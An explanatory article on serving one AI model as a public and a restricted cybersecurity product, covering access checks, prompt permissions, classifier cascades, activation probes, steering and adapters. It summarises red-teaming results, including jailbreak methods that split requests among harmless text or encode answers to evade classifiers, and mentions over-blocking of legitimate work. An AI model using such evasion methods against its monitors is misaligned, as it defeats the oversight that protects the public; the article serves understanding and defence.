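# Giving one AI model two levels of refusal on cybersecurity tasks: methods, jailbreak resistance and limits

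## One set of weights, two products

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one large language model as two products. It offered Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run critical infrastructure. Anthropic's launch announcement described them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. When someone asks Fable for help with certain work in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the safeguards send the request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos answers the cybersecurity requests itself.

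Anthropic has continued to offer both products, apart from a suspension that began in June, and released new versions of both in September (5.1) and November (5.2). The November versions again share one model, with the stricter safeguards in Fable, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI also reserves unrestricted cyber access for vetted researchers, governments and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

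### Weights, refusals and blocks

A model's weights are the numbers that are set during training and determine what the model can do. Running the model doesn't change them. When a user sends a request, software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The computer combines these numbers with the weights, layer after layer, and the intermediate results are called the model's activations. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. A model that works as an agent generates text in the same way, but some of that text consists of commands. Other software carries out the commands and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there.

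A refusal is one of the answers this process can produce. Training made declining the likely continuation of certain requests, so the tendency to refuse is stored in the weights and copied with them. A block is imposed by a separate system, which reads the exchange or the model's activations and stops the model from answering, whatever it would have said. In Fable, a detector that uses little compute screens first, and a second AI model helps decide whether to block. To get past a refusal, an attacker needs wording that makes a helpful answer more likely. If the system can also block answers, the attacker must keep it from recognising what is going on.

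Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June release, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes Fable and Mythos as two "configurations". A configuration is a set of weights plus the safeguards and access rules under which a developer offers it. The public configuration is open to everyone and has cyber safeguards on, while the restricted configuration is for vetted users and has some of those safeguards lifted. The gap between the two is the difference in the harmful cyber work a user can do with each.

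When Fable's safeguards pass a request to Opus 4.8, a different set of weights produces the answer, so Anthropic treats Fable's overall behaviour as a mixture of two models. The shared weights produce the answers in sessions where no safeguard triggers, which made up more than 95% of sessions in the company's early data.

### Why a developer wants two products

Much of computer security is dual use, meaning useful to both attackers and defenders. Anthropic's work on the Firefox browser, for example, put the same bugs to both uses. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found crashes in version 147, and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, fixed the underlying flaws in version 148. Anthropic then built a test from the same crashes, in which a model was given 50 categories of crash and asked to write a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants. Mythos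 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so these exploits were not complete attacks on a real user's machine.

A single product cannot reliably serve defenders and shut out attackers, because requests often do not show who is asking. A security engineer may ask for an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, so that colleagues repair it first, and a criminal may ask for the same exploit in the same words. Either can claim that the system's owner has given permission, and the model usually has no way to check. In Anthropic's behavioural tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another of the company's recent models. With two products, the company examines an organisation before giving it access to the less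 restricted one, and can then allow requests that it would block from a stranger.

How much harm a wrong answer does depends on its uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with the model beyond what other available tools already allow. An account of a famous attack gives almost no uplift if any search engine will return it. Uplift also depends on the baseline chosen. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 provides no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8, because the safeguards send such tasks to Opus 4.8. That conclusion holds as long as the safeguards recognise the tasks.

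Attackers will try to get past the safeguards with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that defeat them. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful tasks instead of just one. Anthropic expects determined attempts because criminals can make money from the skills the safeguards block. Developers look for weak points first by red teaming, which means making authorised attempts to break a system.

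For two months before the June release, the public had no access to a model of this class. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but decided against general release because its capabilities had increased so much. Instead, it gave a limited set of partners access for defensive work through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers found them. The programme had about 50 organisations until Anthropic enlarged it in June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, called it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer had at first kept from the public entirely. OpenAI had acted out of general caution about a system that turned out to be harmless, while Anthropic was specifically worried that anyone with a credit card could obtain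 unknown flaws in nearly all the software in use. Anthropic said in April that it hoped to release models of this strength to everyone once its safeguards were good enough, and by June it had decided that they were.

### The alternatives and their costs

Anthropic could have continued to withhold the model. This option depends least on safeguards, because people can't jailbreak a model they can't use, but it mostly hurts people with no interest in hacking. Fewer than one session in twenty set off Fable's safeguards, and some of those were harmless, whereas withholding the model would have prevented every public session. Users would have missed real benefits. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 converted a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the release by thezvi,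 described a step change in the model's help with drafts and small programs. Defenders outside Project Glasswing would also have gone without the model.

A second possibility is to train two separate models, a public one that is poor at hacking and a restricted one that is good at it. Jailbreaking the public model would then give an attacker little help, because the model would lack the skill. But the company would pay twice for much of the training and for the testing, since each model would need its own evidence. At present Anthropic can test one set of weights and apply many of the results to both products. It ran its June tests of agent safety only on Mythos 5 and applied the findings to Fable, reasoning that Fable inherits the model's behaviour.

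A developer can also try to keep the dangerous skill out of the weights, by leaving material about attacks out of the training data or by holding back progress in that area during training. With version 5.2, Anthropic limited the model's gains in a different area, certain research skills that could speed up AI development, such as tuning the low-level code that runs on AI chips. Help Net Security reported that the company rated the model roughly level with Opus 5.5 in these skills and found related abilities, such as agentic coding, unaffected.

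Hacking looks harder to separate out, because finding a flaw in code takes much the same understanding as writing or repairing it. Models can also pick up skills that nobody deliberately taught them. Anthropic did not explicitly train its models to predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, yet Mythos-class models did this better than sophisticated systems dedicated to proteins. The larger objection is that removing the skill from the weights would defeat half the purpose, because defenders would lose it too and there would be no Mythos to give them.

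Anthropic chose one model with two sets of safeguards. This lets the company train once while giving vetted defenders the model's full cybersecurity skill and the public nearly everything else. Safeguards are also much quicker to change than weights. Within two days of launching Fable 5, Anthropic changed how the model handles requests about building frontier language models, and it later made the model block fewer harmless biology requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the current version.

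However, the product that anyone can buy still has the dangerous skill, so its safeguards have to hold against every customer. They also block some legitimate work, because Anthropic tuned them cautiously in order to release sooner, and it acknowledged that this would frustrate some users. Customers lose some privacy too, since at launch Anthropic required all traffic on both products to be stored for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. The options can be combined, as in version 5.2, where training limits AI research skills and the cyber safeguards are added around the finished model.

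### Mythos is not an unrestricted model

The version of Mythos that customers get still has safeguards, though Anthropic's wording sometimes suggests otherwise. Its September system card describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having more permissive safeguards, which fits the customer product, and in another as having none, which fits the set-up in which the company measures the model's abilities.

The refusals trained into the shared weights remain even when every outside safeguard is off. Anthropic measured them with 61 requests that break its rules, including requests for malware, code to knock websites offline and software to spy on people without their consent. Testers ran each request ten times with the blocking system off, because blocks would have hidden the model's own response. Mythos 5 refused 90.25% of the time. On a matching set of 61 sensitive but permitted requests, such as testing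 a website for vulnerabilities, it helped 99.64% of the time. Mythos Preview refused 95.41% of the prohibited requests and helped with 91.12% of the permitted ones, so Mythos 5 refused slightly fewer prohibited requests and far fewer permitted ones. Version 5.1 refused at about the same rate as Mythos 5.

A refusal rate of 90% on openly malicious requests is a weak defence against someone who disguises the request or tries again, but it does mean that vetted users of Mythos will still meet refusals. Because the two products share weights, training the model to refuse more security work to protect the public would also make it refuse defenders, unless it had a reliable sign of which product it was running in.

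The product names don't reliably show which safeguards are on. Anthropic's launch plans included giving biomedical researchers access with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cyber safeguards in place. The announcement calls this arrangement Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another. Claude Security, a service that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs, also runs on Mythos. Every customer on the Claude Enterprise plan can use it, including those not vetted for direct access. All these cases use the same weights but different safeguards and access rules, so a statement about what "Mythos" will do has to specify both.

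Anthropic does have something closer to an unrestricted model, which it uses for testing. The "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5 that biology testers used was a snapshot, a copy saved earlier in training, without the usual safeguards against harmful requests. Such a version is useful because testers can't tell whether a model could do a task that it refuses. In a simulated campaign to discourage people from voting, the fully trained model refused essentially from the first turn, while a helpful-only variant met 67.1% of the criteria for success.

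A helpful-only version has different weights from the model Anthropic released, so its results apply to the released model only by inference. For the biology tests, Anthropic expected the two to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities but did not compare them directly. Even after helpful-only training, the model's written reasoning on a small share of biology tasks addressed whether it should refuse, though it generally went on to help. Anthropic took the June cyber results from the final Mythos 5 with safeguards off, the same model that vetted defenders use, so those results apply to it directly.

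Selling one set of weights as two products raises three questions. How does a company make identical weights behave so differently, and where in the system does it do this? How much skill, time and money does it take to break through the public safeguards, given that Anthropic thinks it is likely impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely? How long does the difference last once attackers have had months to work on it and other models have improved?

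## Where the difference in behaviour can be placed

A developer can make two configurations differ at any point between the customer's account and the weights. The developer's servers can apply different rules depending on which account sent a request. The developer can also change the text the model receives, or add a classifier, a separate AI system that checks exchanges and can block them. Inside the model, the developer can alter the activations while it runs, add a small set of extra weights, or retrain it.

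*Safety Context Injection* (2026), a paper on defending models against jailbreaks, distinguishes methods that change the weights during training from methods that work at inference time, while the model is answering. A server can apply an inference-time change to one request and leave it out of the next.

### Account and identity checks

An identity check determines which of the other settings a customer gets. The check itself doesn't change the model's calculations, and the weights stay the same unless the server sends that customer's requests to another model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that a developer could verify applicants' identities and ask for a statement of intended use, much as banks do with new customers, before giving them access to dual-use capabilities.

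OpenAI runs a scheme of this kind called Daybreak, which began as a pilot named Trusted Access for Cyber. It has a Blue tier for defensive work, such as analysing malware, and a Red tier for authorised attacks, such as testing whether an exploit works on a company's own systems. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a business that applies must first prove its identity through Persona, a verification company, and OpenAI then reviews whether it is suitable. Even after approval, an owner of the business's account must turn the setting on for a particular project, and software gets the reduced safeguards only if it uses that project's key. For GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable restricted model, OpenAI by default also requires customers to register the network addresses from which their software will connect.

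Once a company has set up the scheme, moving a customer from one configuration to the other takes little time or money. OpenAI's project setting takes up to about 15 minutes to apply. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) puts the one-off cost of commercial identity verification at under $2 per user, though finding out whether an organisation needs exploit code takes more work than verifying identity.

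Identity checks fail when someone steals a vetted customer's credentials or when the vetted customer is the attacker. Wybitul warned that requiring certificates would shut out legitimate researchers whose countries don't issue them, and that linking real names to requests creates a risk of surveillance.

### Permissions written into the prompt

The system prompt is text that a developer places ahead of the user's messages. It could tell the model to refuse requests for exploits in one product, and tell the same model in another product that the user is a vetted security researcher. Switching is easy because only the text changes and the weights stay the same. The difficulty is getting the model to follow the text closely enough.

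*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) studied this with "safety configs", which describe in ordinary language what a model may and may not produce. One config, for a game studio, allows blood and dead bodies but no severed limbs. Each answer got a helpfulness score from 0 to 1, which became negative if the answer broke the config. A refusal scored 0. Prompting an ordinary model to follow the configs worked badly. The score of GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, fell from 0.281 to 0.251 when prompted this way, and to 0.222 when the prompt also contained five worked examples.

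The researchers then trained models to follow configs. They generated many configs, paired each request with a better and a worse answer under a given config, and trained the models to make the better answer more likely. The trained models followed configs considerably more closely, including configs that had not appeared in training. This is an example of conditional refusal, in which training changes the weights once and the same weights then refuse or help depending on the policy the model is given.

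*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusing cybersecurity requests by topic is too crude, and proposes judging each request along several dimensions that affect the balance between attack and defence. Developers could then set different policies for different deployments.

A user can imitate a written permission because the model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and training can teach a model to give priority to the system prompt. But that priority is a learned tendency, like a refusal, and clever wording can weaken it. The model's computation includes no check of who wrote a sentence, so if a user writes something that resembles the permission, the model may treat it as real. Wybitul makes the same objection to any safeguard that infers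 a user's purpose from the conversation, since the user supplies the conversation.

A permission that the server enforces doesn't have this weakness. A request to OpenAI's models can specify a Daybreak tier. Anyone can specify the Red tier, but the server grants access only if OpenAI has approved it for the organisation and project behind the request. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* states that "the model ID alone doesn't grant access". Nothing a user writes to the model can change these approvals, so an attacker would have to steal a key or obtain approval under false pretences.

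The two kinds of permission can work together. In the scheme that Zhang and colleagues propose, the developer reviews each config and gives end users an interface with the config already fixed. End users never get direct access to the controllable model, because a malicious user could then supply their own config. This stops users from editing the real permission, but the model still has to ignore a forged one later in the text.

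### Classifiers and routing

With a classifier, the model alone no longer determines whether a request is answered. OpenAI combined classifiers with refusal training for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's scale for dangerous abilities. It trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company also used classifiers to look for suspicious activity and route high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. Vetted users could keep using GPT-5.3-Codex.

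Anthropic's fallback from Fable to Opus follows the same pattern, but its operation depends on where a customer uses Fable. In Anthropic's own apps, the fallback is automatic, and users see a notice identifying the model that answered. Developers who call Fable from their own software get a block by default, along with a category of reason, and can turn on automatic fallback. Unless they do, every answer they receive comes from the weights that Fable shares with Mythos.

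To give a vetted customer the restricted configuration, the server only has to relax the classifier or skip it. The public configuration is the expensive one, because the developer has to screen its traffic and keep an older model running. Screening also produces false positives, which are harmless requests that the system blocks. OpenAI at first applied its checks to whole accounts, so a user whose legitimate work looked suspicious could lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex for unrelated work. The company planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a post on a personal blog, cited dozens of false positives that users had reported on the public page for OpenAI's coding tool.

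The classifier can also miss things. Developers want it to be fast, so it is sometimes less capable than the model it monitors, and Wybitul notes that attackers can exploit this gap in capability. In *Safety Context Injection*, the separate system blocks clearly dangerous requests and forwards the others with an added note on safety, so the model itself decides whether to refuse the doubtful ones.

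### Steering, and a safeguard that users couldn't see

Steering changes the model's activations while it runs. A developer first records the activations at one layer for many requests that the model refuses and many that it answers. Subtracting the average for the answered requests from the average for the refused ones gives a vector, v, that points roughly from answering towards refusing. For a new request, the developer can then replace that layer's activation, h, with h + αv before it reaches the next layer. A positive α makes refusal more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero turns steering off.

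The addition takes very little computing power and doesn't change the stored weights. But a direction found this way usually affects other behaviour as well as refusals. If α is too large, the model starts refusing harmless requests or its answers get worse, and if α is too small, it still gives dangerous answers. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025), a paper on models that handle both images and text, reports that safety instructions in a prompt also often make a model refuse harmless requests.

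Anthropic's first safeguard against outsiders using Fable for frontier AI development was of this type. It changed prompts and internal activations without telling users. After protests, Anthropic replaced it within days with a classifier that triggers a visible fallback to an Opus model, and had updated the system card to describe the change by 11 June. The purpose was still to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. The classifier targeted narrow areas such as pretraining pipelines and AI chip design.

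With a visible fallback, users know that a weaker model wrote the answer, so they can complain about a false positive or take the work elsewhere. If the change is hidden, a poor answer looks like an ordinary mistake, and a researcher measuring the model's abilities may record a result that the safeguard has distorted. Secrecy does have one security advantage, which is that attackers have a harder time working out which wording set off the safeguard. Anthropic gave up that advantage in this case, where the people affected were mostly paying customers doing technical work.

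The change also made Fable easier to assess. Steering keeps the same weights but produces a variant of the model, so tests of the unsteered model may not apply to it. Fallback sends the request to Opus, which Anthropic had already tested and released. When Anthropic revised the system card, it removed a footnote about the alignment properties of models with the first safeguard (how reliably they behave as intended) because it no longer applied.

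### Adapters and removable modules

An adapter is a small set of trained weights that a developer adds to a finished model. One widely used kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For example, a table of weights W might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two smaller tables, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together these hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. The model then runs with W + BA in place of W.

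The two products share weights in the sense that both use the same file containing W, so a server can keep one copy in memory and add different adapters for different customers. But with an adapter, the model computes its answers using W + BA instead of W. The developer could add BA to W permanently and delete the adapter, and the answers would not change apart from tiny rounding differences, although no one would then describe the weights as shared. Test results for the base model therefore don't automatically apply to the base model with an adapter.

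The adapter may only remove refusals, which leaves the dangerous skill in the public model, or it may supply the skill itself. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) doubt that a LoRA adapter can supply the skill, because it may be too small to learn everything a model would normally learn in pretraining, the first stage of training on huge amounts of text.

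An alternative called GRAM builds removable parts into the model from the start. Each layer has a large core module and several small ones, each assigned to a sensitive subject. When the training text is about cybersecurity, for example, the cybersecurity module runs alongside the core and always learns, while the core learns only some of the time. On ordinary text, the core always learns, and a randomly chosen small module occasionally runs with it so that the core works well with or without the small modules. For public use, the developer switches off the sensitive modules, which removes much of the model's knowledge of those subjects.

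The researchers scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict text on a given subject equally well. A score of 1 means as good as the ordinary model. In a small trial with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the subjects it was meant to keep, while separate models that had never seen the unwanted subjects scored 0.96. On one subject it was meant to lose, where a lower score is better, GRAM scored 0.61 and the separate models scored 0.65.

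A larger trial used a model with 800 million weights and real texts on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again performed about as well as separate models. The researchers then tried to restore the missing subjects by training on about half a million tokens of relevant text. GRAM resisted this roughly as well as models that had never seen the material, and much better than models from which developers had tried to erase it after training. For five combinations of subjects, GRAM needed a fifth of the training compute of separate models.

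These results are promising for virology, where much of the danger lies in specialised knowledge, but less so for hacking. The cybersecurity texts in the trial were research papers, and the score measured how well the model predicted such papers. The core also learned from a lot of ordinary code, which may be enough for finding flaws in software. The largest model in the study had 5 billion weights. The researchers expect an attacker with more data or computing power to recover some of what GRAM removes.

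### Separate models at OpenAI and Google

Full fine-tuning resumes training on new examples and can change every weight, so it produces a second model. Roland and colleagues point out that running a separate model is inefficient when few customers use it.

OpenAI combines this approach with relaxed safeguards on its public models. It gave vetted users a more permissive variant, GPT-5.4-Cyber, followed by GPT-5.5-Cyber in May 2026. According to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI trained the newer variant mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

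OpenAI illustrated the levels in its announcement with a flaw that was already public. On the standard GPT-5.5, a request for an exploit was either blocked or refused. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber also set up the live attack. OpenAI attributes the looser behaviour of GPT-5.5 under Trusted Access to its classifiers. That explains why the request was no longer blocked, but loosening a classifier can't by itself make the model help with a request it would otherwise refuse. OpenAI may also change the prompt for vetted users, or the model may answer the same request differently on different runs.

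In August 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* introduced the Blue and Red tiers. Blue gives access to GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, without the safeguards outside the model. Removing them barely changed how often Sol complied with a set of advanced security requests, because the refusals were in its weights. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, starting from Sol, to refuse less and do better at certain tasks.

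OpenAI's pages strongly suggest that Blue customers use the same weights as the public. The company describes Blue as Sol without the guardrails, and its troubleshooting guide lists the ordinary Sol model as the model behind Blue. Its overview of Daybreak, updated for the GPT-6 models, adds that selecting Red in a request does not switch the customer to another model. These descriptions don't strictly rule out an adapter loaded under the same name. The cyber models' weights do differ from the public model's because OpenAI trained them further, whether that training changed all the weights or only added some.

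| Access | Models | Safeguards | Same weights as the public model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | General-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Yes |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reduced refusals | Apparently |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard | Apparently |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Reduced refusals | Apparently |
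| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval | Reduced refusals | No |

Further training can have side effects. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on one of OpenAI's tests of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did best on a difficult exploit-writing test with a limit of 300 steps, though its lead narrowed when the limit was 600. A customer who moves from Blue to Red therefore gets a model that refuses less but is sometimes less useful.

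GPT-6 Cyber, the restricted model released in November, differs from GPT-6 Astra in skill as well as in what it refuses. It is a further-trained version of Astra and outperformed it on most security tasks, including tasks that Astra attempted without refusing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Someone who jailbreaks Astra would therefore not get all of GPT-6 Cyber's skill, whereas someone who fully breaks Fable's cyber safeguards would get the restricted model's full skill. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber as High on its cyber capability scale and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, the level above.

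Google has also chosen specialised models. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model built on its general-purpose Flash model, and described it as better than Flash at finding and repairing flaws. It planned to offer the model only to governments and trusted partners, through a tool called CodeMender. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the later Fairwind Program, which gives selected cloud customers, government agencies and security companies a newer version, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. They get the model with CodeMender, which is set up to find, check and repair flaws.

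## How the blocking system works

Suppose a Fable user pastes in the code of a program with a known flaw and asks for an exploit. While the model processes the text, a probe, which is a small detector that takes little compute, scores the model's activations. The probe runs on all traffic. If the score is low, the model answers as usual. If it is high, the system passes the exchange to a classifier. According to Anthropic, the probe and classifier scores together determine whether the system blocks the exchange. In Anthropic's apps, a block triggers the fallback to Opus.

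The checks continue while the model works, so on a long task the block may come late. Anthropic applied Fable 5's safeguards to 410 sessions in which the model tried to write exploits for flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The safeguards flagged 407 of the sessions, after an average of 27 turns (rounds in which the model acts and reads the result). In the early turns, the model reads and compiles code, which probably looks much like ordinary programming.

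### How a linear probe works

Anthropic modelled Fable's safeguards on a system for blocking questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe its probe, which is linear. It multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the results, and adds a constant:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are the activations, the w's are the probe's coefficients and b is the constant. A standard formula, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then turns z into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. If p is above a chosen threshold, the system escalates the exchange to the classifier.

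In an invented example, three activations are 2, 0.5 and −1, their coefficients are 1.5, −0.4 and 0.6, and b = −1. The sum is 3 − 0.2 − 0.6 − 1 = 1.2, so p is about 0.77. The system would escalate this exchange at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

To find the coefficients, developers run the model on many exchanges labelled harmful or harmless, record the activations, and adjust the coefficients until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The model's weights do not change.

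The label covers a whole exchange, but the probe must score every token before it is clear how the exchange will end. To deal with this, Cunningham and colleagues averaged z over the latest 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm. If fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is about −1.4 and the exchange still looks harmless. In use, the probe keeps a running average instead, which requires storing only one number.

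The other change deals with conversations that start innocently and turn harmful later. Their openings look like those of harmless conversations, so ordinary training would push the probe towards scoring both at 50%, which is useless. The researchers therefore weighted each position in proportion to e^z, using the averaged z. A position with z = 3 then counts about 148 times as much as one with z = −2. As a result, the probe is penalised very little for rating the innocent opening of a harmful conversation as harmless, but heavily for confidently flagging a conversation that stays harmless. When the researchers left out both changes, more jailbreaks got past the probe.

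Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model already computes to write its answer. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier has to process the conversation itself, and even a small one with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

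The activations may also be harder to manipulate than the answer. Anthropic argues that an attacker can find wording that changes what the model writes but has much less control over its internal states. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. But the attackers in those exchanges weren't adapting to the probe. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifier did.

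A probe also works only with the model it was trained on, because the same activation means different things in different models. Anthropic reported in June that it reused Fable's classifier for a public contest to attack Fable-like safeguards on Opus 4.8, but trained a new probe on Opus 4.8 using the same data.

### Combining the probe with a classifier

The blocking system is a cascade in which a classifier examines only the traffic that the probe flags. Blocking everything the probe flags would stop far too many harmless requests, and running a good classifier on all traffic would take a lot of compute. The cascade mostly avoids both problems.

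Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 100,000 exchanges are harmful. The probe flags 5,000 exchanges (5% of traffic), including 99 of the harmful ones. The classifier examines only the flagged exchanges and catches 98% of the harmful ones among them, so the two together catch 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97%, of all harmful exchanges. If the classifier uses 20% as much computing power per exchange as the main model, running it on 5% of traffic adds 0.05 × 20%, or 1%, to the computing power the main model uses.

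The cascade also reduces false positives. Of the 5,000 flagged exchanges, 4,901 are harmless. If the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of these, it stops 49 harmless exchanges, compared with 4,901 if the probe had blocked everything it flagged.

The classifier only checks exchanges that the probe escalates, so in this example the pair could never catch more than 99%. Developers therefore set the probe's threshold low and accept many false alarms at that stage. In June, Anthropic said the probe escalated traffic that looked suspicious, but by September it was describing this as traffic that looked related to cybersecurity, which would include a lot of innocent work.

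In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic and the system blocked 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges ended in a block. For each of them, the system combined the two scores:

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined score is −0.25, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a positive probe score. Combining the scores works better than using the classifier's score alone because the two detectors make different mistakes. On the red-teaming exchanges, the probe's and classifier's scores agreed less than those of two separate classifiers did. The coefficients 0.55 and 0.45 apply to a system that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 against questions about weapons, and Fable's cyber safeguards may use different ones.

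### How the classifier is trained

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed the training method at Anthropic and described it in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They started with a "constitution", a set of rules listing the kinds of content to allow and to block. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allowed explanations of the properties of household chemicals but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. The allowed categories are needed because a classifier trained only on harmful examples tends to block anything on the same subject.

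The researchers then had a helpful-only model write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed any accidental refusals. Software made many variants of these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The variants kept the original labels because their meaning had not changed. The researchers also used automated red teaming, in which a model was given descriptions of known jailbreaks and generated new ones, including attacks spread over several messages. They added ordinary harmless requests to limit false positives.

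Finally, they fine-tuned a language model on all these examples to work as a classifier. The classifier that checked answers predicted at every token whether the full answer would be harmful, so the system could stop an answer partway through. Classifiers generally improved with a larger starting model, more examples and more kinds of variant.

Anthropic began with a collection of exchanges that broke its cybersecurity rules and added variants imitating the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then had automated red teamers generate attacks, added those attacks to the training data, and repeated the process. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because they make large-scale abuse possible. An agent can test an exploit, fix it and try the next target, which someone who only had the exploit explained would have to do themselves.

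Anthropic can retrain the classifier without changing the model. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend both products. Before restoring access on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

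### The first generation, 2025

Sharma and colleagues built a system with two classifiers, one that read the user's input and one that read the model's output. They first tested a prototype whose classifiers were as large as the model they guarded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of those people took an active part. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give.

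The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. Many of the most successful reports exploited the grading, either by rewording questions until they were nearly innocent or by drawing out very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected points. One report that looked like a universal jailbreak depended on a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

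The researchers also replayed a sample of the attacks against different combinations of defences and found that the classifiers stopped far more of them than refusal training did. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training, a rate that was probably low because so many questions had been reworded. Training the model to refuse reduced the rate only to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

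The prototype was impractical because it blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed content. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In automated tests on chemical weapons questions, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

Unlike those tests, a public demonstration in February 2025 involved human attackers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the same research, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

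### The second generation, 2026

Further red teaming exposed two weaknesses in the first design, both caused by checking the input and the output separately. Attackers could get a harmful request past the input classifier by scattering pieces of it through harmless material. They could also get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question, which the output classifier did not see. These methods often made the model less capable. Two attacks of this general kind lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. The gap between the two results suggested that attackers might find other methods that reduced capability less.

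Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier, which checks the request first and then reads the request and the answer together as the model writes. This roughly halved the rate at which red teamers found serious breaks in the safeguards, but the safeguards needed 50% more computation because a larger model now had to read the answers.

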